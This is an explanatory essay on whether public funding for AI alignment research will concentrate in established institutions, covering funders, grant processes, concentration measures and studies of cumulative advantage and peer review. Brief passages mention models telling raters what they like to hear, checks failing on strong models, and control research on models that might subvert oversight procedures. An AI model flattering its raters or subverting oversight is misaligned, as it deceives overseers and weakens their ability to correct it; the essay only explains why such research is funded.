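# Will public funding for AI alignment research concentrate in established institutions?

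## Public alignment money, and what concentration in incumbents means

Alignment research is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Developers train a modern AI model in large part by rewarding outputs that people or other programs rate highly, and nobody can simply read off what the training has produced. The model may tell its raters what they like to hear, whether or not it is true. A check that catches this in a weak model can fail on a strong one whose work people can no longer follow. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, bases its case for public funding on this risk in its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

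Companies and private foundations have paid for most AI alignment research, but governments now fund it too. Britain runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have designed AI Forge, which DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes as research on AI for national security. Public alignment funding means money from government bodies for alignment research, including government-run funds that companies or foundations help finance. The Alignment Project is one of these, with £5.6 million of its money coming from OpenAI.

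A common forecast is that established institutions will receive most public money for alignment research, as they do in much of science. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which institutions the forecaster means and how one counts.

### Who does the research, and who pays

AI companies probably employ the most people working on alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a foundation-funded survey, lists safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that work on interpretability (finding out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour), oversight and tests for deception. The surveyors estimate that, "in some sense", more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff across the industry adjust models' behaviour through training. But safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large companies in the survey, and less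 than 1% at the company with the smallest share.

Outside the companies, university groups do much of the published work, and the field now attracts mathematicians and economists as well as computer scientists. Specialist non-profits are smaller and often younger. One of them, Redwood Research, works on "control", which means designing procedures for getting useful work out of a model that might be trying to subvert those procedures. Governments also do research. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI Security Institute employs over a hundred technical experts.

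A single line of research can draw money from foundations, governments and companies. Arb Research estimated that 10 to 50 full-time researchers were working on "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, with funding from two foundations, the British and Canadian government institutes, and AI companies.

The largest private funder outside the companies is Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its figures come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The best collection of figures for other donors is the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Its compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns that some money appears twice, once when a large donor gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one spends it. For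 public funding, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published the AI Security Institute's budget to 2029/30. Dollar values for British sums use the October 2026 rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million.

| Payer | Amount | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
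| Longview Philanthropy | $60m in 2025; $350m expected in 2026 | AI safety grants, mostly by donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing in 2025; $250m expected in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, AI's effect on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30m in 2025; $100m expected in 2026 | AI misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m in 2025; $30m expected in 2026 | Mostly existential risk from AI |
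| Schmidt Sciences | $10m in 2025; $20m expected in 2026 | Academic research on AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | $89m in 2025/26; about $80m in 2026/27 | The whole institute, including its testing of models |
| Alignment Project | $36m in total since July 2025 | Alignment research, from public, company and foundation money |

Almost none of these sums is for alignment alone. The clearest case is the OpenAI Foundation, which was finalising more than $130 million of "AI resilience" grants when Zaremba set out four areas for them in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Only one of the four, model safety, includes alignment. Longview's figure for 2026 is even rougher, because the bulletin's compiler got it by doubling the first half of the year.

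Even so, private funding still exceeds public funding by a wide margin. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than the roughly $322 million that DSIT plans for the AI Security Institute over the four years to 2029/30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since promised the institute a further £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, but that money must cover testing, research and technical standards together. Alignment is also not a large part of what the British state spends on AI. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over four years, nearly seven times the institute's planned budget for the same period.

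Company spending on safety is the hardest to estimate. Zaremba, who helped found OpenAI, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no sum. Arb Research put Google DeepMind's declared 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, which excludes most of the computing behind its Gemini models. Safety teams make up at most five per cent of staff, and five per cent of that spending is £65 million, or about one year's funding for the AI Security Institute. This estimate is crude, because the true staff share could be well below five per cent and computing could push the cost far above £65 million.

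Public money is, for now, a minor part of the field's funding. It could still matter a lot to a university group without foundation funding, but very little to a non-profit that already has tens of millions of dollars.

### From call to decision

A public funder starts by announcing what it wants to fund, how much it will give and who may apply. Reviewers judge the proposals, and someone with authority over the budget decides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives the timetable for one such scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers at academic institutions and non-profits. Applicants first submit a statement of eligibility and a short expression of interest, and the institute picks a shortlist in two to four weeks. Each shortlisted team then spends about two weeks on a full application, with help from one of the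 institute's researchers, and gets a decision within four weeks of submitting it. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases.

Established organisations could gain at any of these points. The call may exclude everyone else. A large university has an office that writes applications, reviewers may know its name, and the official who decides may know its staff. Payment in arrears can also favour established organisations, because a two-person non-profit, unlike a university, may be unable to cover three months of salaries while it waits for the money.

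Foundations work differently, which matters because they have already picked many of the field's incumbents. According to the funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. A typical grant needs active approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

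### Which incumbents?

An incumbent institution is an organisation that already had money, reputation or staff in AI or a related field before the public programme opened. Almost anyone who could write a credible proposal meets this definition, so the prediction that incumbents will win is almost uninformative unless it specifies which kind.

For elite universities, the forecast is that those winning the most awards will be the ones that rank highest on most other lists. This is easy to check, and some programmes make it much more likely. DARPA (2026) wants the research in AI Forge to be university-led, which ensures that universities will win awards but doesn't determine which ones.

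The same grant can count as going to an incumbent or a newcomer, depending on whether the forecast is about elite universities or established AI researchers. For example, the Alignment Project has funded economists at Yale and MIT to apply the theory of incentives to AI systems. Both universities are elite, but the economists are newcomers to AI research.

Safety non-profits backed by foundations can be incumbents even when they are very young. Timaeus got its initial funding, $143,000, in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It later merged into Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving for which Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and FAR.AI raised more than $30 million from several foundations (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder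 Support*, 2026). For these groups, the forecast would be that those who won private money go on to win public money as well. It might fail because the largest non-profits don't apply. A British grant of £200,000 is about $268,000, and Resolution's award is nearly 600 times that. A non-profit on that scale may decide that the application and monthly reporting are not worth its time, so its absence from a list of public awards would not show that reviewers had rated it poorly.

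AI companies have the staff and the computing power for alignment research, but their main role in the public programmes is as backers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back the Alignment Project, and the Challenge Fund accepts applications only from academic institutions and non-profits. Companies also run small schemes of their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. A forecast that companies will dominate should therefore be about their influence over what others study and which tools they use, which a count of grants would not measure.

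Defence contractors and national laboratories become contenders for alignment money when it passes through defence budgets. Defence has a strong precedent for concentration. According to Chatham House, a few large firms, the "primes", came to dominate most defence markets after the Cold War, although newer companies such as Anduril and Helsing have recently broken in. But a rule that research must be university-led would prevent a prime from leading a project, however good its connections, so the forecast that contractors will win funding looks weaker for AI Forge than the programme's military purpose would suggest.

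The government's AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. Even if the Alignment Project had been funded entirely from that budget, which it was not, more than half would have been left for other things. Much of Britain's public money for AI safety probably never reaches outside applicants, so a study of grants alone will leave it out.

### Three measures and a baseline

Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations, or one class of organisation, receive most of the grants or money. If n organisations receive funding, their shares of the total, from largest to smallest, are s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, which add up to 1.

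The simplest measure is the share of the top few recipients. For the top three it is

C₃ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

Anyone can understand it, but it ignores everything below the third place and cannot tell one giant with two dwarfs from three equals.

The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of all the shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares gives large recipients extra weight. The index is 1 when one recipient takes everything and 1/n when n recipients share equally. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal recipients that would produce the same concentration, so an index of 0.25 corresponds to four equal recipients.

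The Gini coefficient measures inequality, through the gaps between every pair of recipients:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) ÷ 2n

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one recipient among many has everything. It does not measure how many recipients there are, so it is 0 whether two universities split a budget evenly or two hundred do. The Herfindahl index is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

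Private funding for AI safety comes mostly from a few donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has clear 2026 estimates for nine donors, totaling about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for 56% of that and the top three donors for 90%. The Herfindahl index is 0.38, about what it would be with two or three donors of equal size. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors in the bulletin have been in the field for a long time.

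These numbers need a baseline before they can show whether a concentration is surprising. It is surprising for a group of universities to win 70% of the grants if it submitted 30% of the applications, but not if it submitted 70%. One obvious baseline is the applicant pool, which shows whether selection favoured a group among those who applied, but leaves out those who were ineligible or thought they had no chance. The other is research capacity, such as the share of a country's AI researchers that a group employs. This includes the missing applicants, but it treats the existing distribution of researchers as fair, even though earlier grants helped to create it. If there is cumulative advantage, meaning that a win now raises the chance of winning later regardless of merit, a programme can award grants exactly in proportion to capacity and still perpetuate an old imbalance.

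### Twenty British grants

The Systemic AI Safety Grants show how much the answer depends on the unit of analysis. They were the AI Security Institute's first grant scheme and paid for work on the risks of putting AI into hospitals, courts, telecom networks and other systems that society relies on. Only a few of the projects are alignment research in the strict sense, but the funder is the same and the list of winners is complete.

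The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how the institute chose 20 of over 300 applications for grants of up to £200,000 each, a success rate below 7%. The applications came from universities, businesses and non-profits in Britain and abroad. Two bodies within UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the evaluation. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the field to 82, an expert panel assessed those for merit and potential impact, and the institute made the final selection.

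Count the first-named organisation on each project as its lead. Oxford leads three projects, Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each, and 13 other organisations lead one each, which makes 16 leads in all. The top three hold seven grants of 20, or 35%. The Herfindahl index is

H = (3² + 2² + 2² + 13 × 1²) ÷ 20² = 30 ÷ 400 = 0.075

With 20 grants, the lowest possible index is 0.05, when each grant goes to a different organisation. An index of 0.075 corresponds to about 13 equal recipients. The Gini coefficient among the 16 leads is also low, at 0.17. No single institution dominated by any of these measures.

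The Gini coefficient of 0.17 leaves out everyone who applied and got nothing. If, hypothetically, 150 organisations had applied, including the 134 unsuccessful ones would raise the coefficient to 0.91, even though the grants were the same. The Herfindahl index would not change, because it adds up squared funding shares and theirs are zero. A Gini coefficient for research funding is close to useless unless readers know whether it includes unsuccessful applicants.

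The grants went to many institutions, but mostly to one kind. Ten members of the Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive British universities that win a large part of the country's research income, lead 14 of the 20 projects. The ten are Oxford, Edinburgh, King's College London, Cambridge, Glasgow, Imperial College London, Leeds, Nottingham, Queen Mary and Southampton. Three other universities, Coventry, East Anglia and Ulster, lead three more. The Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI and data science), the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and a company, Newtons Tree, lead one each. If these are treated as five classes, the Herfindahl index across them is 0.52, where the minimum possible is 0.2.

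No foundation-backed safety non-profit, large AI developer or defence contractor leads a project. A forecast that incumbents would win was right here about elite universities but wrong about the other kinds of incumbent. The scheme's subject may explain part of this, since it is some way from what most safety non-profits do.

The 14 of 20 awards that went to Russell Group universities could be an ordinary result or strong evidence of favouritism, depending on what share of the fundable applications came from those universities. The institute did not break the 300 applications down by university when it announced the winners, so the published figures cannot settle the question. If Russell Group members submitted 70% of the fundable applications, a random draw would give them 14 or more awards about six times in ten. At 50%, this would happen about once in 17 draws, and at 40%, less than once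 in 150.

Counting only project leads also raises the share held by elite universities. Many of the projects have partners, including Anglia Ruskin University, a maritime robotics company and the Canadian institute Mila. Counting every named organisation once per project gives 30 places, of which Russell Group universities hold 16, so their share drops from 70% to 53%. However, the lead usually controls the budget, and partners may receive only a small part of it.

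With only 20 grants, a single award can shift these figures. If one of Oxford's three grants had gone to a new organisation instead, the top three's share would have been 30% and the index 0.065. The figures also count grants rather than pounds. The institute published the ceiling of £200,000 but no individual amounts. If Oxford's three projects had each received the maximum and the other 17 had received half of it, Oxford would hold 26% of the money with 15% of the grants.

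## Cumulative advantage: whether early grants bring later ones

Oxford's three grants out of 20 would matter little unless early grants make later ones more likely, in which case a small early lead could grow into a large one. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after the line in Matthew's Gospel that whoever has will receive more. Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, introduced the latter name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968).

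Merton wrote mostly about credit. He argued that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do comparable work, colleagues give the famous one most of the recognition. His example was the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Someone as able as the members is always left out, in what Merton called the "41st chair", and has much lower standing for lack of the title. Merton thought institutions worked in the same way. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, quote his remark that "centers of demonstrated scientific excellence" get far more resources than centres that have yet to establish themselves.

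A grant could help its holder win the next one in three ways. Reviewers may take it as a sign of quality. Winners may apply again while losers give up. The money could also pay for staff and results that make the next proposal better. A funder that wants to spread its money needs to know which of these is happening. If reviewers favor past winners, it can hide past awards from them. If good applicants give up after a rejection, it can write to them and ask them to reapply. If the money makes laboratories better, though, later grants are going to stronger applicants, and it is harder to call the outcome unfair.

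### Two laboratories and some tokens

A simple model called Pólya's urn shows how much chance alone can concentrate funding. Two equally good laboratories, A and B, start with one token each. Each grant goes to a laboratory with probability equal to its share of the tokens, and the winner gets one more token. Each laboratory has a one-half chance of winning the first grant. The winner then holds two of the three tokens, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning the second.

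Suppose the funder makes n grants. Any particular sequence in which A wins k of them and B wins the rest has probability

k! (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

Every order in which A can win k of the n grants has the same probability, because changing the order only rearranges the numbers being multiplied. There are n! ÷ (k! (n − k)!) such orders, and multiplying this count by the probability of each one gives 1/(n + 1). This does not depend on k, so A is as likely to win none of the grants as to win half or all of them. As n grows, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one laboratory ends up with more than three quarters of the grants.

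The effect shows up quickly. After 20 grants, there is a 48% chance that one of the two laboratories has won at least 16, compared with about 1% if a coin toss decided every grant. With ten laboratories instead of two, the largest ends up with 29% of the grants on average, and the expected Herfindahl index is 0.18, where equal shares would give 0.1.

A very unequal distribution of grants does not prove that the winners were better or that they benefited from cumulative advantage, since either could produce it.

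The result also depends on the model's assumptions, most of all on how much one grant adds to what a laboratory already has. If both laboratories start with ten tokens, the chance that one ends up with more than three quarters falls from 50% to about 2%. The model also assumes that a laboratory's odds are proportional to its tokens. If they depended on the square of its tokens, one laboratory would eventually win every grant, and if they depended on the square root, the two would drift back towards equal shares. The model leaves out newcomers and limits on how many projects a laboratory can run, both of which would reduce concentration in practice.

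### How unequal funding is at large agencies

Research money is very unequally distributed, and more so among institutions than among researchers. The best-studied case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. *On the Biomedical Elite* (Katz and Matter, 2017) analysed NIH research grants from 1985 to 2015, and *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2021), by two NIH officials, extended the figures to 2020. For Britain, *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (Ma, Mondragón and Latora, 2015) examined more than 43,000 projects that the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded between 1985 and 2013. EPSRC is one of the two bodies that ran the evaluation for the Systemic AI Safety Grants.

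| Study | Funder and period | Share going to top researchers | Share going to top institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and Matter | NIH, 2010 | Top 10%: 40% | Top 10%: 78% |
| Lauer and Roychowdhury | NIH, recent years to 2020 | Top 1%: nearly 10% | Top 10%: about 70% |
| Ma and colleagues | EPSRC, 1985–2013 | Top 8%: about half | Top 8%: about half; top 20%: over 90% |

The two American figures for institutions differ partly because Katz and Matter counted a wider range of grants. They also treated Harvard's medical school and its main campus as separate organisations, so the true concentration was probably higher than 78%.

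At the NIH, funding inequality among researchers has grown since the 1990s, although it fell somewhat between 2018 and 2020. The top 1% of researchers received 8% of project-grant money in 1998 and nearly 10% in recent years. Lauer and Roychowdhury calculated that the increase in their share was worth about $420 million in 2020, enough for some 800 average grants, and that it went to about 300 people. Nguyen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) found that the number of researchers holding three or more project grants tripled between 1991 and 2020.

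Nine of the ten institutions that received the most NIH money in 1978 were still in the top ten in 1987, according to The Scientist. Katz and Matter found that individual researchers who started in the top funding ranks also tended to stay there.

Cumulative advantage would explain all this, but so would funding policy or an existing ranking of universities. EPSRC made fewer and larger grants after 2001 and set up doctoral training centres at selected universities. Such a policy concentrates money even if no grant affects the next. A programme can also confirm an existing ranking. Germany's Excellence Initiative gave extra money to selected universities. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* reviews earlier work which found that the vast majority of them already held leading or average positions in research.

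The concentration of NIH money has also become a political complaint recently. In an opinion piece, *The Unhealthy Concentration of Federal Health Research Funding*, Greene (2025) wrote that over half of the agency's research grants in 2024 went to 20 congressional districts. The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as those districts' share of the country's biomedical researchers.

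### Are the winners simply better?

Perhaps the same people keep winning grants because they are the best researchers. Kwiek and Roszka describe the "sacred spark" hypothesis, which holds that some scientists are superb from the beginning. In earlier research, they found that the most productive tenth of Polish scientists had accounted for about half of the country's research output throughout the past three decades. If output is that unequal, a funder that gives half its money to a tenth of its researchers might just be funding the most able. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* criticizes the Matthew effect but accepts that real differences in quality should produce some of it.

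This argument is weakened by the fact that output depends partly on money. A scientist with three grants and ten staff will usually publish more than an equally able one with neither, so a list of publications cannot show whether the grants or the high output came first.

One way around the problem is to compare only applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but they can hardly tell the 20th best from the 21st. If there is money for exactly 20, those two applicants are nearly alike except that one gets a grant, so a large difference in how they fare afterwards is probably due to the grant.

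### Narrow winners and narrow losers

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this design to compare people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a €250,000 early-career grant from the main Dutch programme for young scientists. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners raised more than twice as much per person as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. More of them also became full professors (28% against 19%). Gerritsen, Plug and van der Wiel, in *Up or out?*, also a cut-off study of Dutch grants, likewise found that winning one raised the chance of a successful career in science.

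Better research does not seem to explain why early winners get more grants later. In Bol and colleagues' data, applicants who narrowly won had published no more before the competition than those who narrowly lost, and the grant did not noticeably raise the winners' publications or citations afterwards.

Bol and colleagues attribute a "substantial portion" of the gap in later funding to rejected applicants being less likely to apply again. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners, and this was not because they had left academia or the country.

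Their percentages suggest that reapplication accounts for roughly a third to a half of the gap between winners and losers, assuming that those who gave up would have done as well as those who tried again. If they were weaker applicants, the share is smaller. Among those who applied again, 25% of the losers (10 ÷ 40) and 44% of the winners (26 ÷ 59) were successful. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, which closes about 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers and still succeeded 44% of the time, 18% of them would have won instead of 26%, which closes about half of it.

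The rest comes from the winners' higher success rate when they did apply. Reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant, or the grant may have given the winners time to write a better proposal, and the Dutch data fit either explanation.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a much larger replication, found a weaker effect across 109,624 applications to 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won early-career funding later won again from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the overall gap therefore came from differences that already existed between winners and losers.

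Like the Dutch study, the replication found that winners were more likely than losers to apply again. Among applicants of average quality, an estimated 36% of winners and 29% of losers did so within five years. But reviewers did not give previous winners higher scores, and may even have given them slightly lower ones. The effect was also weaker at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, possibly because it offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who miss out, though this is only one funder.

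The reason the Dutch effect was so much larger is unclear. The Dutch programme funds every applicant above a fixed score and none below it. Most programmes in the replication had no such rule, so the researchers had to estimate the cutoff, which makes the comparison less reliable. The Dutch programme is also the country's main source of money for young scientists, so winning or losing there may matter more.

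### When losing seems to help

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found nearly the opposite about the losers. Among junior scientists who applied for the NIH's standard project grant between 1990 and 2005, they compared 561 narrow winners with 623 narrow losers. A near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years. But the losers who stayed wrote better-cited papers than the winners. Over the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in the field, compared with 13.3% of the winners'. The winners received $0.29 million more NIH funding per person in the first five years, but that lead was gone in the next five.

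The losers may have done better only because the toughest of them stayed. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing weak performers from the winners' group until both groups had lost the same fraction of their members. The losers still did better, and the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably made people better.

The replication gives a good reason to doubt this. Losers may apply again only if their work is going well, while winners apply again regardless. Comparing only those who reapplied would then match the best losers against winners of all kinds, and removing some of the winners does not fully fix that. When the replication included everyone near the funding cutoff, whether or not they had reapplied, winners and losers had similar citations after the first competition. One of the study's referees also said that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of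 the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

The finding that the funding gap closed matters more for concentration. It suggests that people who keep applying can make up for an early rejection, at least at an agency with frequent rounds and a large budget. A small programme that runs once every year or two gives them fewer chances.

The most recent British evidence is closer to the Dutch result. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed people who applied for early-career awards from the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Winners later raised more research income than similar losers, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations, although women who won were cited more than women who lost. Because the review scores were incomplete, the researchers could not compare people on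 either side of a cut-off. Instead they weighted the two groups to match on age, publications, earlier funding and other characteristics, but the winners may still have been better in ways the data did not capture.

In their figures, most of the geographical concentration of awards was already present in the applicant pool. Applicants from London, Oxford and Cambridge made up 49% of applicants and won 51% of the awards. At the final stage, working at one of these institutions made no significant difference to the chance of success, whereas having held research funding before roughly doubled the odds.

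### Status without the money

A grant brings both money and prestige, so the effect of prestige alone is hard to measure. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) isolated it by studying life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a rich American foundation, had appointed as investigators. The appointment is a high honour, but the institute's money could not have improved papers published before it, so Azoulay and his colleagues counted citations only to those papers. They matched each one with a paper by a scientist who had won a lesser early-career prize. The two papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year and had been cited at almost the same rate up to the appointment.

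The honour had a small effect. In the version published in 2014, it increased citations by an average of 12%, according to MIT News. The increase was mostly limited to papers from the year before the appointment, which received 24 more citations over ten years than the average of 68 for comparable papers. Papers that were already three years old showed no increase.

Azoulay and colleagues found a larger boost for papers in new areas of science, and no clear effect for papers on established topics. The boost was also larger for papers in less prestigious journals and for work that drew on several fields. This fits the theory that people rely on reputation when they cannot easily judge the work. These findings are about citations, and showing whether grant reviewers favour known names would take separate evidence. Still, if reputation counts most where quality is hardest to judge, it should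 count for a lot in a young field like alignment.

### How much of the objection survives

In the Dutch data, the later success rate jumps at the funding line and nowhere else. Differences in ability probably don't explain this jump, since ability would also have to jump at exactly that point.

The objection that ability explains later success is still strong for applicants further from the funding line. Over eight years, the best Dutch applicants raised about €450,000 more than the worst. The jump at the line accounts for €180,000 of that, or 40%. The other 60% could well reflect ability, or advantages that people had before they first applied. The replication found a smaller jump, so ability could explain an even larger share there.

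All these studies also follow people, whereas forecasts about alignment funding are usually about institutions. A university with hundreds of applicants is like a laboratory that starts with many tokens, so one more grant or a run of bad luck barely changes its chances. If a rejection discourages one applicant, others there will still apply. That may be why the list of top institutions is so stable even though one grant has a fairly modest effect on one scientist.

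### A field with few past grants

Few people have ever held a public grant for alignment research. If only earlier alignment grants helped applicants win new ones, nobody would have much of an advantage yet, and luck in the first rounds could shape the field for years.

Even a strong Matthew effect among individuals, however, would need several rounds to concentrate the money. The Systemic AI Safety Grants had 20 winners and about 280 losers. If they all had equal merit and the Dutch result held, a past winner would be 2.6 times as likely as a past loser to win again. If the institute made another 20 awards to people from the same group, the earlier winners would get about three of them, compared with one or two without any cumulative advantage. First-time applicants would dilute the effect further.

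But reviewers will probably give credit for track records in other fields. A proposal to test whether a model can evade its safeguards looks more credible from a team with a record in computer security. A proposal to prove that an AI system stays within set limits looks more credible from specialists in formal verification, who prove mathematically that software meets its specification. A long list of machine learning papers will help with almost any alignment proposal, although making models more capable takes different skills from finding out what is wrong with them.

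A laboratory's existing record can matter far more than luck. Suppose each grant is awarded by drawing a token at random, and the winner gains another token. If an established laboratory starts with four tokens for its record in machine learning and an equally good rival starts with one, the established laboratory can expect 80% of the grants in the long run. Its rival has only a one in 16 chance of ending up ahead.

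Rejection may also affect applicants differently in alignment research. An economist or a machine learning professor who fails to win an alignment grant can return to their usual subject and its funders. Someone at an alignment non-profit has fewer alternatives and may well apply again. If so, the rejected applicants who drop out would include many established researchers from neighbouring fields, and reapplication would favour alignment specialists. The large replication offers little guidance on this because, as one of its referees pointed out, its statistical model leaves out the emergence of new fields.

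For universities, the advantage predates any alignment programme. The Systemic AI Safety Grants were the AI Security Institute's first scheme, so earlier grants from the same funder cannot explain the Russell Group's 14 awards. Ma and colleagues identified a core of universities that held many EPSRC grants and worked mainly with one another. Imperial College London and Oxford were among the universities that stayed in this core throughout the 28 years studied, and both lead projects in the new scheme.

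## Whether peer review disfavours new ideas and unknown applicants

More than 150 outside reviewers read the applications for the Systemic AI Safety Grants before the institute chose its 20 winners. If those reviewers preferred familiar ideas or names, they could have favoured Russell Group universities even if past grants gave those universities no advantage. Critics of peer review often say that reviewers do have this preference, which they call conservatism.

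The claim that peer review disfavours new ideas and unknown applicants covers four different complaints. A novelty penalty is a lower score given to a proposal because its ideas are new or unusual. A prestige effect is a higher score given because of who the applicant is or where they work. Reviewers may also prefer work close to their own, whoever proposes it. And a panel that averages its scores may reject proposals its members disagree about, even if no member is biased.

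People often conflate a bias against new ideas with a bias against unknown applicants. The economist Lars Lefgren, quoted in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, describes a common complaint that the NIH favours big names "who don’t have the most exciting or novel research", which combines the two. But the biases can have opposite effects on the same application. When a famous professor proposes a strange idea, the professor's reputation helps the application and the idea's novelty hurts it.

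### How an average loses a proposal

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of 10, and the funder supports any proposal that averages at least 7. The first gets 7 from every reviewer, which averages 7.0. The second gets 10, 10, 9, 3 and 2, which averages 6.8. The funder supports the first and rejects the second, even though three reviewers scored the second higher than anyone scored the first. One more point from either sceptic would have got the second proposal funded, and a funder that ranked by the middle score instead of the average would have preferred it by 9 to 7.

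Whether the funder has made a mistake depends on whether the sceptics have spotted a fatal flaw or the enthusiasts have seen something worth more than several solid projects. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) notes that agencies typically rely on a simple average of reviewers' ratings, and argues that this works against novel ideas because they less often get high ratings from everyone.

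Many panels also let reviewers learn what the others think, which could further reduce a disputed proposal's chances. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this in two grant competitions at an American medical school, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. The reviewers scored proposals from 1 to 8 or 1 to 9 without knowing who had written them. The researchers then showed most of them a made-up range of scores, attributed to other experts, and let them change their own.

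Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with theirs, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. When the researchers asked for reasons, reviewers who had seen lower scores tended to list weaknesses in the proposal, while the others more often wrote that they stood by their judgement.

If the five reviewers of the disputed proposal behaved like this, the three enthusiasts would lower their scores by 2.28 points in total and the two sceptics would raise theirs by 0.90. The average would fall from 6.8 to about 6.5. Part of that drop would occur because enthusiasts outnumber sceptics, not because of negativity.

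The asymmetry is also less certain than the main figures suggest. Reviewers who had given a very high score could not see a higher one, nor could those who had given a very low score see a lower one. When Lane and colleagues kept only the middling scores, whose reviewers could have seen either higher or lower ones, the average cut was 0.63 and the average rise 0.56, a gap that chance could easily produce. Adjusting for each reviewer's original score widened the gap to 0.66 against 0.50. The experiment did not test whether novel proposals in particular lost out, because the researchers used "conservative" to mean a project with few weaknesses.

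### Do new ideas get lower scores?

The best evidence that reviewers penalise novelty comes from another medical school competition. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 short proposals on endocrine disease to 142 of the school's researchers. The reviewers gave 2,130 scores, about 15 each, and applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

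A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its novelty would be one half.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the most novel proposal would be expected to score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the topic, the author's publication record and the proposal's length and format. This estimate assumes a linear relationship, but a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

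This result is less secure than the random assignment of reviewers might suggest, because nobody can assign novelty at random. It rests on 689 of the scores, for proposals whose authors' records the researchers could check. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misunderstand ideas outside their own knowledge, but admit that very novel work might really have lower expected results.

In their data, reviewers marked novel proposals down on average. They disagreed a great deal about all proposals, but scores for the most novel were no more spread out than scores for the rest. This does not fit the theory that novel proposals lose because they divide reviewers.

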